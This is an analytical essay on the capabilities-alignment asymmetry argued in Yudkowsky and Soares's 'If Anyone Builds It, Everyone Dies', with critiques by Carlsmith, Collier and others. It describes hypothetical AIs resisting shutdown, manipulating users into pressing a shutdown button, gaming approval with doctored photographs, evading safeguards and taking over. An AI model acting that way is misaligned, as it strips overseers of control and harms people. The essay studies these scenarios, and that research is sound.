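# The capabilities-alignment asymmetry in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

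## The claim in 2022 and in the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on this danger, and Soares is its president. Much of their case rests on the claim that training makes an AI more capable far more dependably than it gives the AI the goals its developers intended. Yudkowsky published an earlier version of this claim in 2022. The two versions overlap a good deal but depend on slightly different assumptions.

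Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose you train an AI to paint your barn red. It may end up preferring smooth, regular arm movements, approving looks from you, or bright colours, and most likely a jumble of such things. Any of these preferences gets the barn painted. If the AI is also clumsy and leaves drips, you can see them and keep training until they go away. But a liking for approving looks stays hidden, because so far it has produced the red barn you asked for. It starts to matter only when the AI finds some other way to get those looks.

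In this report, *capabilities* are what an AI system can do, whatever it is trying to achieve. *Alignment* is the match between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its makers intended. A *proxy* is something that correlates with the intended goal during training but is not the goal itself, like the approving looks. *Out of distribution* means in situations unlike those in training. The *capabilities-alignment asymmetry* is the claim that training produces general ability more readily than intended goals, and that this ability carries over to new situations better than those goals do.

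AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives a roughly accurate description of how training works. An AI model is a collection of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. A formula called the loss function scores each output against the right answer, and a procedure called gradient descent nudges every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After billions of repetitions, the outputs are good. Nobody writes a goal into the weights, and two goals that would lead to the same outputs on all the training examples would get the same scores.

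### Items 21 and 22 of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, would kill everyone. He sets a low bar for alignment, and would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, but that researchers are not on course to solve it on the first critical try.

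Item 21 starts from questions such as what the environment is like, how to find out about it, and which outputs would have which effects. He writes that these questions have "something like a single answer, or a single bucket of answers", and that even a simple training process leads a system to those answers. This happens because a system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which worsen its score, and gradient descent then changes the weights responsible. The same happens to a faulty way of forming beliefs. He describes this feedback with the phrase "reality hits back". The correction also fits easily with whatever the system already gets right, since all true beliefs describe the same world.

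This works only partly for goals. Training does remove a goal that causes bad behaviour in training, which is consistent with item 21. But it doesn't correct a goal that produces good behaviour on every training case and bad behaviour on a wider range of cases. Later experience doesn't correct such a goal either. If a barn painter wrongly believes that paint dries in a minute, it will see evidence against that belief at every barn, and a capable painter will change its mind. But no fact will show that its desire for approving looks is mistaken, because a desire isn't a belief about anything. Yudkowsky expresses this in terms of utility functions, which rank outcomes by how strongly a system prefers them. They have "unbounded degrees of freedom", and there are many different sets of goals that a mind could examine and be content to keep. He concludes that "capabilities generalize further than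 alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

Yudkowsky makes nearly the same claim in item 22, but starts from the question of why ability transfers to new situations at all. His answer is that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work, which is why general intelligence exists and not just a collection of special-purpose solutions. The core suits any environment with enough order, so a species with no evolutionary practice at space travel could walk on the Moon. Elsewhere in the list he compares it to arithmetic. A system that has worked through enough sums learns their common structure, and it is then very hard to make it answer 555 to 222 + 222 as a special exception. In item 22, he says alignment has no simple core of this kind for gradient descent to find.

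The two arguments are worth separating because different discoveries would undermine them. Item 21 would be weaker if developers could make training sensitive to the goal behind a behaviour as well as to the behaviour itself. Item 22 would be weaker if intelligence were a collection of separate tricks, or if "do what your makers intended" were simple to learn.

Soares gave the idea its best-known image, the "sharp left turn", in a post of the same year. He expects that at some point an AI will start to work well far outside its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment will prove shallow at the same time. He compares good thinking to an attractor well, a hollow that things roll into from many starting points, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. The well leaves open what the AI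 is optimising for, and, he writes, "There's no analogous alignment well to slide into." He also argues, as items 21 and 22 do not, that the slide itself damages alignment, because an AI that reasons well about almost any aim has an incentive to avoid shutdown, and this incentive works against whatever training taught it to accept shutdown. In his illustration, a fictional company called OpenMind trains its systems to let operators remove them from games and to answer moral questions correctly, and concludes that alignment was easy, but all of that alignment disappears after the turn. None of this requires recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to be smarter, since humans outstripped chimpanzees without it. Soares admits that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late, because he thinks most of the advance warning has already arrived.

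### The book's chain of steps

The 2025 book spreads the argument over its first five chapters.

1. Intelligence is prediction and steering (chapter 1, "Humanity's Special Power"). Prediction is anticipating what one will observe, and steering is choosing actions that lead to some outcome. Good predictors tend to agree, Yudkowsky and Soares write in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, because there is only one world to predict. Good steerers need not head for the same place, any more than two skilled generals on opposite sides of a war.
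2. Developers grow AIs and do not craft them (chapter 2, "Grown, Not Crafted"). Gradient descent yields a working system without anyone understanding how it works. A biologist can't read a person's behaviour off a DNA sequence, and engineers, as AI Frontiers reports the argument, know even less about how a model's weights give rise to what it does.
3. Training for success at hard tasks produces wanting (chapter 3, "Learning to Want"). The word describes behaviour and implies no feeling. In *Resources for Chapter 3* an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. An AI able to cure ageing would surely need to push past roadblocks and plan its own experiments, the authors argue in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, so companies that train for such feats will train for doggedness too.
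4. The wants are not the intended ones (chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For"). Doggedness pays off in training even when its object is a proxy. Evolution, in the authors' comparison, gave humans a separate desire for hot meals where it might have given them one overriding desire for descendants.
5. Such wants leave no place for people (chapter 5, "Its Favorite Things"). The authors don't expect malice. In a passage that Clara Collier quotes in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of the book, they say that an AI with strange purposes would no more happen to create a future full of flourishing people than humans would happen to keep a prime number of stones in every house.

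The asymmetry lies in steps 1 and 4. Step 3 fills a gap in the 2022 items, which more or less relied on the assumption that a capable system pursues something. If a system could be highly capable without having any goals, there would be nothing to misalign. Step 5 is a separate claim about consequences, because a reader could accept that AIs will end up with unintended goals and still think that some of those goals are compatible with human survival.

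### What survives of the 2022 wording

Item 21 is the best preserved. Its contrast between beliefs and goals reappears in the supplement as "Accuracy converges; steering does not." Its unbounded degrees of freedom become a "free parameter", which is the destination an AI steers towards. According to the supplement, more computing power and data may fix a prediction error without anyone giving it further thought, but nothing comparable moves the destination towards the one humans would choose.

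The new slogan, though, draws the line between what converges and what doesn't in a slightly different place. In 2022 Yudkowsky grouped knowing which outputs have which effects, which is most of what planning requires, with true beliefs. In 2025 planning counts as steering, which doesn't converge. Read literally, this would be a problem for the book's argument, which requires AIs to become good at acting, not just at predicting. But Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that there may be objectively good steering strategies, since one can teach people to drive wherever they hope to go. Only the choice of destination then fails to converge, which brings the 2025 version close to item 21 again.

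The emphasis also shifts from what happens after training to what happens during it. The 2022 conclusion is that an AI's abilities generalise out of distribution but its alignment doesn't. The supplement's chapter 1 material is mostly about what improves as developers train an AI to be more capable. The older point appears alongside the barn painter, where the authors describe a chatbot's friendliness as a balance between many inner mechanisms, and say this balance is liable to settle elsewhere once the AI is smarter or has more control over its surroundings.

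The simple core of item 22 is harder to find in the 2025 book. Yudkowsky and Soares now define intelligence by the work it does, much as a physicist might define an engine as anything that converts other kinds of energy into motion. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster all fit that definition but have very little in common inside. The same is true, they write, of the stock market (which predicts prices), the chess program Stockfish (which steers chess games) and the human brain. A reader who knows item 22 could reasonably see this as a retreat.

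I̶t is less of one than it looks.

Machines that work differently inside can obey the same laws. An abacus and a pocket calculator share no parts but agree on every sum, and both men used arithmetic as a comparison in 2022. Stockfish and the stock market are also narrow systems, whereas item 22 was about general ones. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* repeats the old argument about general intelligence almost unchanged. It argues that more or less the same genes produced brains that chipped handaxes and brains that invented nuclear reactors, so there must be "some underlying pattern" for evolution to exploit repeatedly. Without such a pattern, humans would have needed a special brain area for reactors, much as bees have brains specialised to hives.

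The earlier confidence that the pattern is simple is gone, at least for the AIs that companies now build. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a large language model such as ChatGPT may have no short and complete description, because the machinery behind a single behaviour might occur in a thousand different places. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, they write "We don't know" about how generality works, and they treat generality as a matter of degree. IBM's chess program Deep Blue could play only chess, while a variant of the algorithm behind the Go program AlphaGo also excelled at chess and Atari games.

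So the book's version rewords item 22 more than it drops it, but the rewording loses part of the argument. Simplicity was the reason to expect that gradient descent would find the core and that the core would then work nearly everywhere. A pattern scattered over a thousand places might still give an AI broad ability, but one can't infer that from its simplicity. The supplement offers a more modest reason. If Alice, new in town, memorises the route to each shop while Beth studies a map, Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere. *The Road to Wanting* argues that minds gain in the same way, by small steps, as they move from fixed routines towards modelling the world and searching for plans that work in it. This is a decent argument that ability in one area carries over to others, and it doesn't require a simple core. It leaves open whether an AI could learn its makers'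 intentions in the same map-like way.

Item 22 ruled that out with the claim that alignment has no simple core. The closest claim in the supplement's account of steering is that developers have no simple, non-gameable metric for how far an AI is steering where they want. This is a more practical claim, and a weaker one, because the intended goal might be easy for an AI to learn even if nobody can reliably test whether the AI has adopted it.

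Commentators disagree about whether the book still needs the sharp left turn. Collier complains that the book gives fast takeoff, a rapid jump from subhuman to superhuman ability, two sentences in the introduction and no defence, although she thinks the authors' certainty of doom depends on it. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, argues that the first five chapters hold at any takeoff speed, and that the takeover story later in the book deliberately uses an AI that can't improve itself much. Collier then withdrew her strongest wording but maintained that the book requires a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. The reply seems right about the five steps alone, since none of them mentions speed. But if the change is gradual, today's AIs should be better evidence about later ones than Soares allowed in 2022, and the authors are reluctant to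 use them as evidence when they behave well. They write that the question is which mechanisms produce the good behaviour and what those mechanisms would pursue in a superintelligence, not whether companies can get chatbots to behave for most users in most situations.

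## The theoretical argument: predictions converge, goals do not

Yudkowsky and Soares support the slogan "Accuracy converges; steering does not" with the mathematics of scoring rules and expected utility. They say readers can judge the book without the mathematics. But it shows more exactly than the slogan how beliefs and goals differ.

### Scoring a prediction

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* arrives at a good one by trial and error. If a developer rewards an AI in proportion to the number it assigned to the actual outcome, the AI learns to assign a huge number to every possibility. If the developer then requires the numbers to add up to 100%, the AI learns to put all 100% on the most likely possibility, however unsure it is.

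To see why, take an event with an 80% chance of happening, and let *q* be the probability the AI states for it. The AI earns *q* if the event happens and 1 − *q* if it doesn't, so on average it earns

0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*

which keeps rising until *q* reaches 1. Claiming certainty earns 0.8, and honesty earns only 0.68. (The supplement prints 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8 and leaves out the 0.2 × 0.2 that comes from the times the event doesn't happen. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion.)

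The remedy is to reward the AI with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it gives probability *q* to an outcome that has an 80% chance of happening, its average reward is 0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 0.8.

| Stated probability | Average reward, proportional | Average reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.53 |
| 80% (honest) | 0.68 | −0.50 |
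| 90% | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

Predicting with certainty scores so badly because one time in five the AI has assigned a probability of zero to the true outcome, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Other rules reward honesty too, such as a penalty equal to the square of the error. The logarithmic rule has the further advantage that the total score doesn't depend on how the developer divides up the questions. An AI that forecasts the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground gets the same total whether the developer treats this as one question or two. AI developers use this rule to train models to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares go a bit far when they conclude that there is roughly one really good way to evaluate a predictor, but this matters little to their argument, because under any rule that rewards honesty, a developer can score the AI by comparing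 its forecasts with what happens, without deciding what the AI ought to want.

If two minds start with the same information and both keep getting better at prediction, their predictions converge. Two good models of the view from a window will both predict a blue, grey or black sky, not a plaid one.

Steering can't be scored this way until someone names a destination. In the supplement's example, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes. If a pineapple pizza arrives, Alice has steered badly and Bob has steered well.

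### What the utility theorem leaves open

The authors also cite a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) describes their procedure, which assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and values an uncertain prospect at the average of those numbers, weighted by known probabilities. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent's choices must fit this pattern. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not run in circles. No outcome can be so good or so bad that tiny changes in its probability always determine the agent's choice. Mixing the same third prospect into two gambles must not reverse the agent's preference between them.

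Suppose an agent prefers going to the seaside to staying at home, and staying at home to going to the dentist. It can either stay at home for certain or take a gamble that sends it to the seaside or the dentist. If it is indifferent between these options when the chance of the seaside is 70%, its utilities can be set at 1 for the seaside, 0.7 for home and 0 for the dentist. (The zero point and the size of the units are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.) But an agent that loves the dentist and dreads the seaside can satisfy the theorem's conditions too. The theorem requires an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another but doesn't restrict what it prefers, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call the utility function a completely free parameter.

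An agent that violates the conditions can end up worse off by its own standards. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. That person has a reason to make their preferences consistent, but any of the three cities could still come first.

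Yudkowsky and Soares say the theorem shows that anything which pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by probabilistic beliefs plus a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved less than that, because they took the probabilities as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* classes those probabilities as objective chances. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived beliefs and utilities together. Wikipedia's *Expected utility* explains that he defined probability through an agent's preferences among acts. Savage's theorem therefore fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim better.

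The conditions of Savage's theorem require an agent's beliefs to be consistent with one another, but not to be true. An agent that is almost sure the Moon is a hologram can satisfy all of them. The theorem therefore constrains beliefs about as little as goals, and can't by itself produce an asymmetry between them. The asymmetry comes entirely from the fact that the world corrects beliefs. "AGI Ruin" had already made that argument in item 21.

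### From a free goal to an unintended one

Even if an AI's goals are a free parameter, they needn't be the wrong ones, because developers might be able to choose them as a driver chooses where to steer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore needs a further premise, that developers can't reliably set an AI's goals. The book supports this premise with the example of a barn painter. Several motives could lead to painted barns, so a developer who sees only the barns can't tell which motive produced them.

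These motives can be followed further than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes them. Suppose the owner asks for a grey barn. An AI that likes bright colours will balk, so a developer who includes grey barns in the training can remove that liking. An AI that likes approving looks will paint the barn grey without complaint, but may later find that a doctored photograph of the barn earns the same looks for less work. The developer can train against doctored photographs too, but must first think of them and find a way to detect them. An AI that likes smooth arm movements passes both tests, and may still be sweeping its brush across the barn a week after the job is done. The motives most worth removing may show up only in situations that nobody can safely stage.

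This is a good argument that training leaves the motive underdetermined, but a weaker one that the result will be unintended. That many motives fit the training data doesn't make the intended one improbable. Its probability depends on which motives gradient descent tends to find.

Predictors face the same difficulty. Two models that predict a year of ordinary skies equally well can disagree about a solar eclipse, and their training doesn't settle which is right. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith suspects that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about machine learning is that too many functions fit the limited data. Such a general complaint would also count against image classifiers. They make mistakes no human would make on pictures altered to fool them, yet they often label new kinds of photographs well enough for practical use.

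During training, the asymmetry looks like a difference of degree rather than kind. Forecasts and motives both depend on examples, both can go wrong in situations the examples don't cover, and developers can supply more examples of either. Examples of good forecasts are easier to get, because a forecast can be checked against what happened, while a person or another AI has to judge whether an action was what the developers intended.

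After training, experience keeps correcting a capable AI's forecasts but not its goal, which is the difference in kind that item 21 described. The AI has a reason to accept those corrections whatever its goal, because bad forecasts spoil nearly every plan. A good predictor will also learn what its makers intended, as it would any other fact about the world, but even exact knowledge of their intentions gives it no similar reason to adopt the goal they had in mind. This difference supports the authors' argument only if the AI's goal was already wrong when the AI became able to protect it, and the theory alone can't establish how wrong it would be.

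### Could an AI predict without steering?

If predictions converge and goals do not, an obvious proposal is to build systems that only predict. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason magazine, Neil Chilson (2026) accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. He points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that Google Maps can predict your commute without being able to clear the traffic. He regards language models as systems that predict without steering. Companies build agents out of them, but in his account the parts that set goals and make plans use conventional, interpretable software and are "crafted, not grown".

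The charge that the definition makes the claim a tautology is weak, because Yudkowsky and Soares give a separate, if disputable, argument that successful AIs will want things. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the book's claim that a mind "being trained to succeed" is also being trained to want. Chilson's description of agents fits early ones, which wrapped a language model in a hand-written loop. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train the models themselves to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes on long tasks, so much of the steering is grown in training rather than written by hand.

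Yudkowsky and Soares reply more directly in the supplement, under the heading "Impure Predictors". They argue that predicting the physical world sometimes requires new theories, which require experiments, and that a researcher who finds halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets has to change the plan. Even choosing what to think about next, they say, is a kind of steering. Chilson anticipates this argument and writes that it shows only that systems without agency can't make certain predictions. A weather model that runs experiments, he adds, still can't control the weather.

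He is right that an AI can steer its own research without steering much else. But he concedes in his rejoinder that the best predictors will do some steering, so the remaining question is how much they will steer, and what.

A more careful proposal is to build an AI with superhuman forecasting in some areas but only weak, short-sighted steering. People could use it, for example, to forecast which approaches to building AI are safe. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* describes a system of this sort, in which simple conventional software surrounds the predictor and an operator can, for most purposes, simply turn the system off. The argument assumes an idealised predictor whose outputs are not biased towards bringing about any particular outcome.

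The reply to this is mostly about incentives. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* says that companies have already had AIs that were a bit lazy, and retrained them to push harder. Soares also wrote, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, that people want AIs that can bring about very specific results, such as a cancer cure printed on a piece of paper, and that caring about outcomes comes with that ability. This is a plausible forecast of what companies will build, but it doesn't show that a strong predictor with weak steering is impossible. If governments or companies chose to build only such predictors, the convergence of predictions would be useful, and it would matter much less that goals don't converge.

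### Carlsmith's objection: how exact must the goals be?

Carlsmith's essay contains the most thorough response to the theoretical argument. He published it shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic, and says he speaks only for himself. He reconstructs the book's argument roughly as follows.

1. Current techniques will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to high reward in training.
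2. What such an AI most wants is a world that is basically worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind will be able to take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques, the result will be a world that is basically worthless by human standards.

The asymmetry supports only the first premise. Carlsmith has doubts about that premise, partly because AIs learn human concepts such as honesty from human text early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. He still finds the premise plausible and is willing to accept it. He mainly objects to the argument's assumption that an AI's motives must be exactly right.

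Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI that people trust to run the future without further correction. If its goal were slightly wrong, the result could well be terrible, because it would pursue that goal with enormous power for a very long time. Carlsmith wants to build something more modest, an AI that follows instructions and rejects what he calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He argues that such an AI could be quite strange and still behave this way.

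Carlsmith compares rejecting rogue options to sorting photographs of cats. An AI with a slightly odd concept of a cat may still sort unfamiliar photographs correctly. The oddities matter much more if it has to create the most cat-like image possible, because it then searches for whatever scores highest on the flawed concept. Carlsmith also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. That AI is dangerous only if the two differ in cases where dishonesty would give it power.

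The same reasoning applies to an AI with many drives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an AI has enough drives, at least one will be open-ended, so the AI will always have some use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI some reason to take over, which its other motives or the risk of failure could outweigh. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that takeover has no downside for the AI. That may be fair for a superintelligence facing no serious obstacles, but he is mainly concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research before anyone builds anything stronger.

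I think this objection finds a real gap in the argument but only partly fills it. An AI that behaves strangely in some situations won't necessarily seize power when it can. But the tolerance Carlsmith hopes for depends on how far an AI's circumstances move from its training, and the two sides disagree about how far that will be. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, because it would be smarter and have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might raise an AI's abilities only where it has no dangerous options, then train and test it again after each increase. Kraus similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they expect a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that are too powerful to correct. Carlsmith still calls relying on superintelligences with alien drives extremely dangerous,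 and would bet on it only if nothing better were available.

### Is obedience any easier to train?

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a *corrigible* AI, one that accepts correction, would be a better near-term aim than a sovereign, but they think corrigibility is unusually hard to train. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, they argue that training for it would produce brittle proxies, the same problem as the barn painter's. They also call corrigibility "anti-natural", because an AI that is good at getting around the obstacles in hard problems will tend to be good at getting around its programmers' safeguards, which are obstacles too.

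Their third reason is that nobody has managed to define corrigibility even in a toy model. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* describes an AI with two utility functions, U1 for following instructions and U2 for shutting down cleanly, and a button that switches it from U1 to U2. While pursuing U1, the AI has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. An obvious fix is to give it a single function that equals U1 if nobody has pressed the button and U2 if somebody has.

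Suppose the AI expects a score of 10 from following instructions and 6 from shutting down. It will still try to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. The designer can rescale U2 so that both scores come to 10, which makes the AI indifferent for the moment. But if a setback then cuts the score it expects from following instructions to 4, it expects a higher score if someone presses the button, and one way to bring that about is to frighten the user. Further repairs ran into similar problems. MIRI held workshops on the problem, with participants who included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a really good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into, say, string theory.

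The book left out this work for lack of space, but *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reports that an early draft of the supplement named the technical intuitions from this research as the real reason the authors were so sure that alignment is hard.

The toy AI tries to maximise a score over the future, but Carlsmith thinks corrigibility is different in kind. A person with a firm rule against lying won't lie today, even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. An AI could treat instructions the same way, checking only whether each action follows them now. It would then accept an instruction to shut down even though it couldn't follow any instructions afterwards, and it would have no general reason to protect or press the shutdown button.

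Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful AIs won't work like this, because agents without a consistent utility function waste resources, like Omohundro's taxi passenger. Carlsmith is unconvinced, because such an agent can rank its options consistently at every moment, and time doesn't appear in the theorems. The waste may also be too small to matter. For example, someone who wants to succeed in life usually gains more from a class on public speaking than from making their preferences consistent.

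Carlsmith accepts a more ordinary version of the worry. People will want AIs that pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and rules against breaking the law or resisting shutdown will sometimes get in the way. The AI then has a reason to plan around the rules. If it won't lie, for example, it may find a way to gain power without lying. A rule with too little weight won't restrain the AI's ambition, and one with too much will make the AI too timid to be useful. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that corrigibility originally meant that the AI had no such internal conflict at all, and that current training would at best add an outer layer of rules to a planner with other aims.

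Carlsmith asks for an argument that a small error in an AI's rules would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power, despite identical behaviour in training. Nobody has yet supplied one, and the toy models don't provide it because they concern a different kind of agent. Carlsmith's optimism needs evidence too, and there is very little on corrigibility as a training target. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has proposed removing the conflict by making corrigibility an AI's only goal. Introducing an interview with Harms, Robert Wiblin reported that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks or training runs.

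## The evidence from human evolution

The theory leaves open how wrong an AI's goal would be by the time the AI could protect it. For guidance, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with human evolution in Chapter 4 of their book. Human evolution is the one case where a training process without foresight has already produced a mind that builds rockets.

| | Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|---|
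| The trainer | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| What it adjusts | Genes | Weights |
| The target | Reproductive fitness | A good score in training |
| The result | Human desires | The AI's drives |
| What changes later | Technology | More intelligence and more options |

Reproductive fitness is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves in later generations. Inclusive genetic fitness also counts the copies that relatives pass on. Natural selection and gradient descent both keep changes to internal workings that improve outward results, and neither acts on desires directly.

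*IABIED Book Review* summarises the parable that opens the chapter, in which two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One expects them to care only about fitness, and so to eat for nutrition and have sex for offspring. The other correctly expects them to have a collection of drives that happened to go along with fitness.

### From honeycomb to sucralose

Human ancestors needed calories long before they could understand what a calorie was. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to squirrels, which store nuts for the winter because they have an urge to hide them. A squirrel that understood winter and wanted descendants would choose hiding places it could remember. Real squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of their nuts, according to the few studies the supplement mentions.

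To make humans want nutrition itself, selection would have had to produce genes for a concept of health, for knowledge of how a food's taste relates to its healthiness, and for connecting that knowledge to appetite. Connecting the taste of sugar to an existing reward system was far easier. As long as sweet foods were mostly fruit and honey, an animal that ate what tasted good had a fairly healthy diet.

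Then humans learned to manufacture food. Soares gives Oreos and Doritos as examples in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), and the book adds the sweetener sucralose. Oreos supply more sugar and fat than is healthy, while sucralose supplies none of the energy that made sweetness worth liking. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that people sometimes let their knowledge of nutrition overrule their cravings, so the connection to health hasn't vanished.

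Similarly, the desire for sex led to children until people invented reliable birth control, and birth rates in the developed world are now falling sharply. Sperm banks gave men the chance to have hundreds of offspring, but most men ignored it, and people don't queue to donate sperm as they do for a new video game.

Yudkowsky and Soares think human evolution shows why an AI's good behaviour is poor evidence of what the AI cares about while it has few options. Soares imagines an observer of early humans weighing two theories: that humans care about reproduction, and that they care about other things which happen to lead to it. Both theories predict that humans will reproduce well, and better as they get smarter, so watching them do so can't show which is right. The observer would have almost no clue except how eagerly humans ate honeycomb.

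They also argue that nobody could have foreseen the form the gap would take. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they trace even kindness to an accident. They guess that early primates predicted one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which worked because their brains were alike, and that imagining another's feelings made them feel something similar. This would be why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might instead have evolved loyalty to kin in exact proportions, such as 50% for one relative and 12.5% for another, and no general goodwill.

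The lesson about timing has better support. Birth control came late, after human desires had served reproduction well for a very long time. But the claim that nobody could have predicted how those desires would diverge from reproduction rests on a thought experiment, since nobody was there to try. An observer who knew about taste buds could perhaps have guessed that people would make their food sweeter, but not that they would invent sucralose.

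### The chromosome poll

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also reports an online poll. In it, a "shady superbeing" offers to arrange, for $1, that a million children born next year will each carry one of your chromosomes. The parents have agreed, and the children won't know you. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9% refused. When the price was $10,000, a small fraction of the cost of raising a child, only 30% accepted.

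Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer to having 21,739 children, by dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the right figure is 1,000,000 ÷ 23, or about 43,478. (Dividing by 46 gives the equivalent number of clones.) By the standard of fitness, the offer is therefore twice as good as they calculate, which makes the refusals slightly more striking.

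Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously. Some people may have refused because the superbeing was shady, and others may have accepted because they thought their genes would benefit the children. Yudkowsky's Twitter followers also aren't a representative sample, and about half of the respondents accepted at $1, which hardly shows indifference. The poll is still some evidence that many people don't value spreading their genes for its own sake, since anyone who did would readily pay $10,000.

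### Concepts that selection didn't have

Selection tied appetite to taste rather than nutrition because ancestral brains had no concept of nutrition that genes could connect to appetite. Carlsmith similarly argues that selection couldn't have pointed human motives at inclusive genetic fitness, because humans had no such concept until quite recently. AIs, by contrast, learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early, which is partly why he doubts that their drives will be so strange.

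Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI can know a fact without caring about it, which Carlsmith grants. Humans now understand fitness and still use contraception, but their desires were in place long before anyone had the concept of fitness. AIs acquire the concepts first and get most of their training in how to behave afterwards, so human evolution provides no evidence about what happens in that order.

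The supplement's discussion of squirrels contains a better reply. An AI that can represent "do what's genuinely helpful" can also represent "do what makes the human say you're being helpful", and the training data may fit both. An AI that forms concepts early could therefore learn the intended goal, which was never possible under natural selection, but it could also learn similar, unintended goals.

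In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) consider learning within a human brain a closer parallel to gradient descent than natural selection is. Natural selection changes only the genome, which contains nothing that an organism learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. The three think that you do get what you train for, just as a child raised in a culture where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral will very probably come to think so too.

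In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes and has to build a whole brain. It has no room for a complete guide to lying, and early humans had to look honest before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe. Genes that made people care about honesty, at least some of the time, were a compact way to make them look honest. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it has less need of such a shortcut. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less say that this is speculation, but it would mean that finer control over behaviour needn't bring finer control over motives. Unlike an AI, the child in the example also has a brain that evolved among other people's moral opinions.

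### The actress and the drunks

Collier points out that today's most capable AIs are trained on human writing, which encodes human values and modes of thought. She sees this as a reason to doubt that AIs will turn out as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

Their answer appears in *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, a page about Anthropic's chatbot. They compare a language model to an actress who watches the drunks in a bar and learns to imitate any of them on request. She doesn't become drunk, and a language model likewise learns to switch between a huge number of human voices without any one of them taking over.

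Acting offers a small version of the capabilities-alignment asymmetry. If an actor does two hundred push-ups during a musical number, the audience can conclude that he is strong, because he has to be strong to do them. But they can't conclude that he is wicked from seeing him play a villain, or kind from seeing him play a kind man, because he can play either role without having the trait.

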